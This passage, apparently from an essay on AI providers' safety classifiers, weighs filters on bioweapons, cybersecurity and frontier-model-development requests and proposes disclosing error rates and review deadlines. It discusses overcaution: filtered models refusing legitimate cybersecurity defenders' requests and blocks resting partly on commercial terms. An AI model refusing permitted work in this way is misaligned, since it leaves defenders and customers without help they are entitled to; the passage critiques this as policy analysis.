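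The argument for these filters is strong for biological weapons, if Anthropic's tests are right, because an attacker couldn't get the same help from an unfiltered model. It is weaker for cybersecurity. Bianco thinks downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, a determined attacker loses little by using one, while defenders who use the filtered models still have requests refused. The protection these filters give therefore depends on how far the restricted models are ahead of the downloadable ones, which changes with every release.

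It also doesn't obviously cover everything that providers block. Anthropic's category for frontier model development rests partly on its commercial terms. Its efforts to protect the model's reasoning are easier to justify on safety grounds, because a competitor could train a copy on that reasoning and release it without safeguards. But they also protect Anthropic's business, so a customer has reason to ask for more evidence than it would for blocks on weapons content.

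Even where the provider should make the final decision on what to block, it could disclose the classifier's version and error rate. It could also set a deadline for reviewing reported mistakes. Neither Anthropic's approval email nor OpenAI's instructions for reporting a wrong block includes such a deadline.
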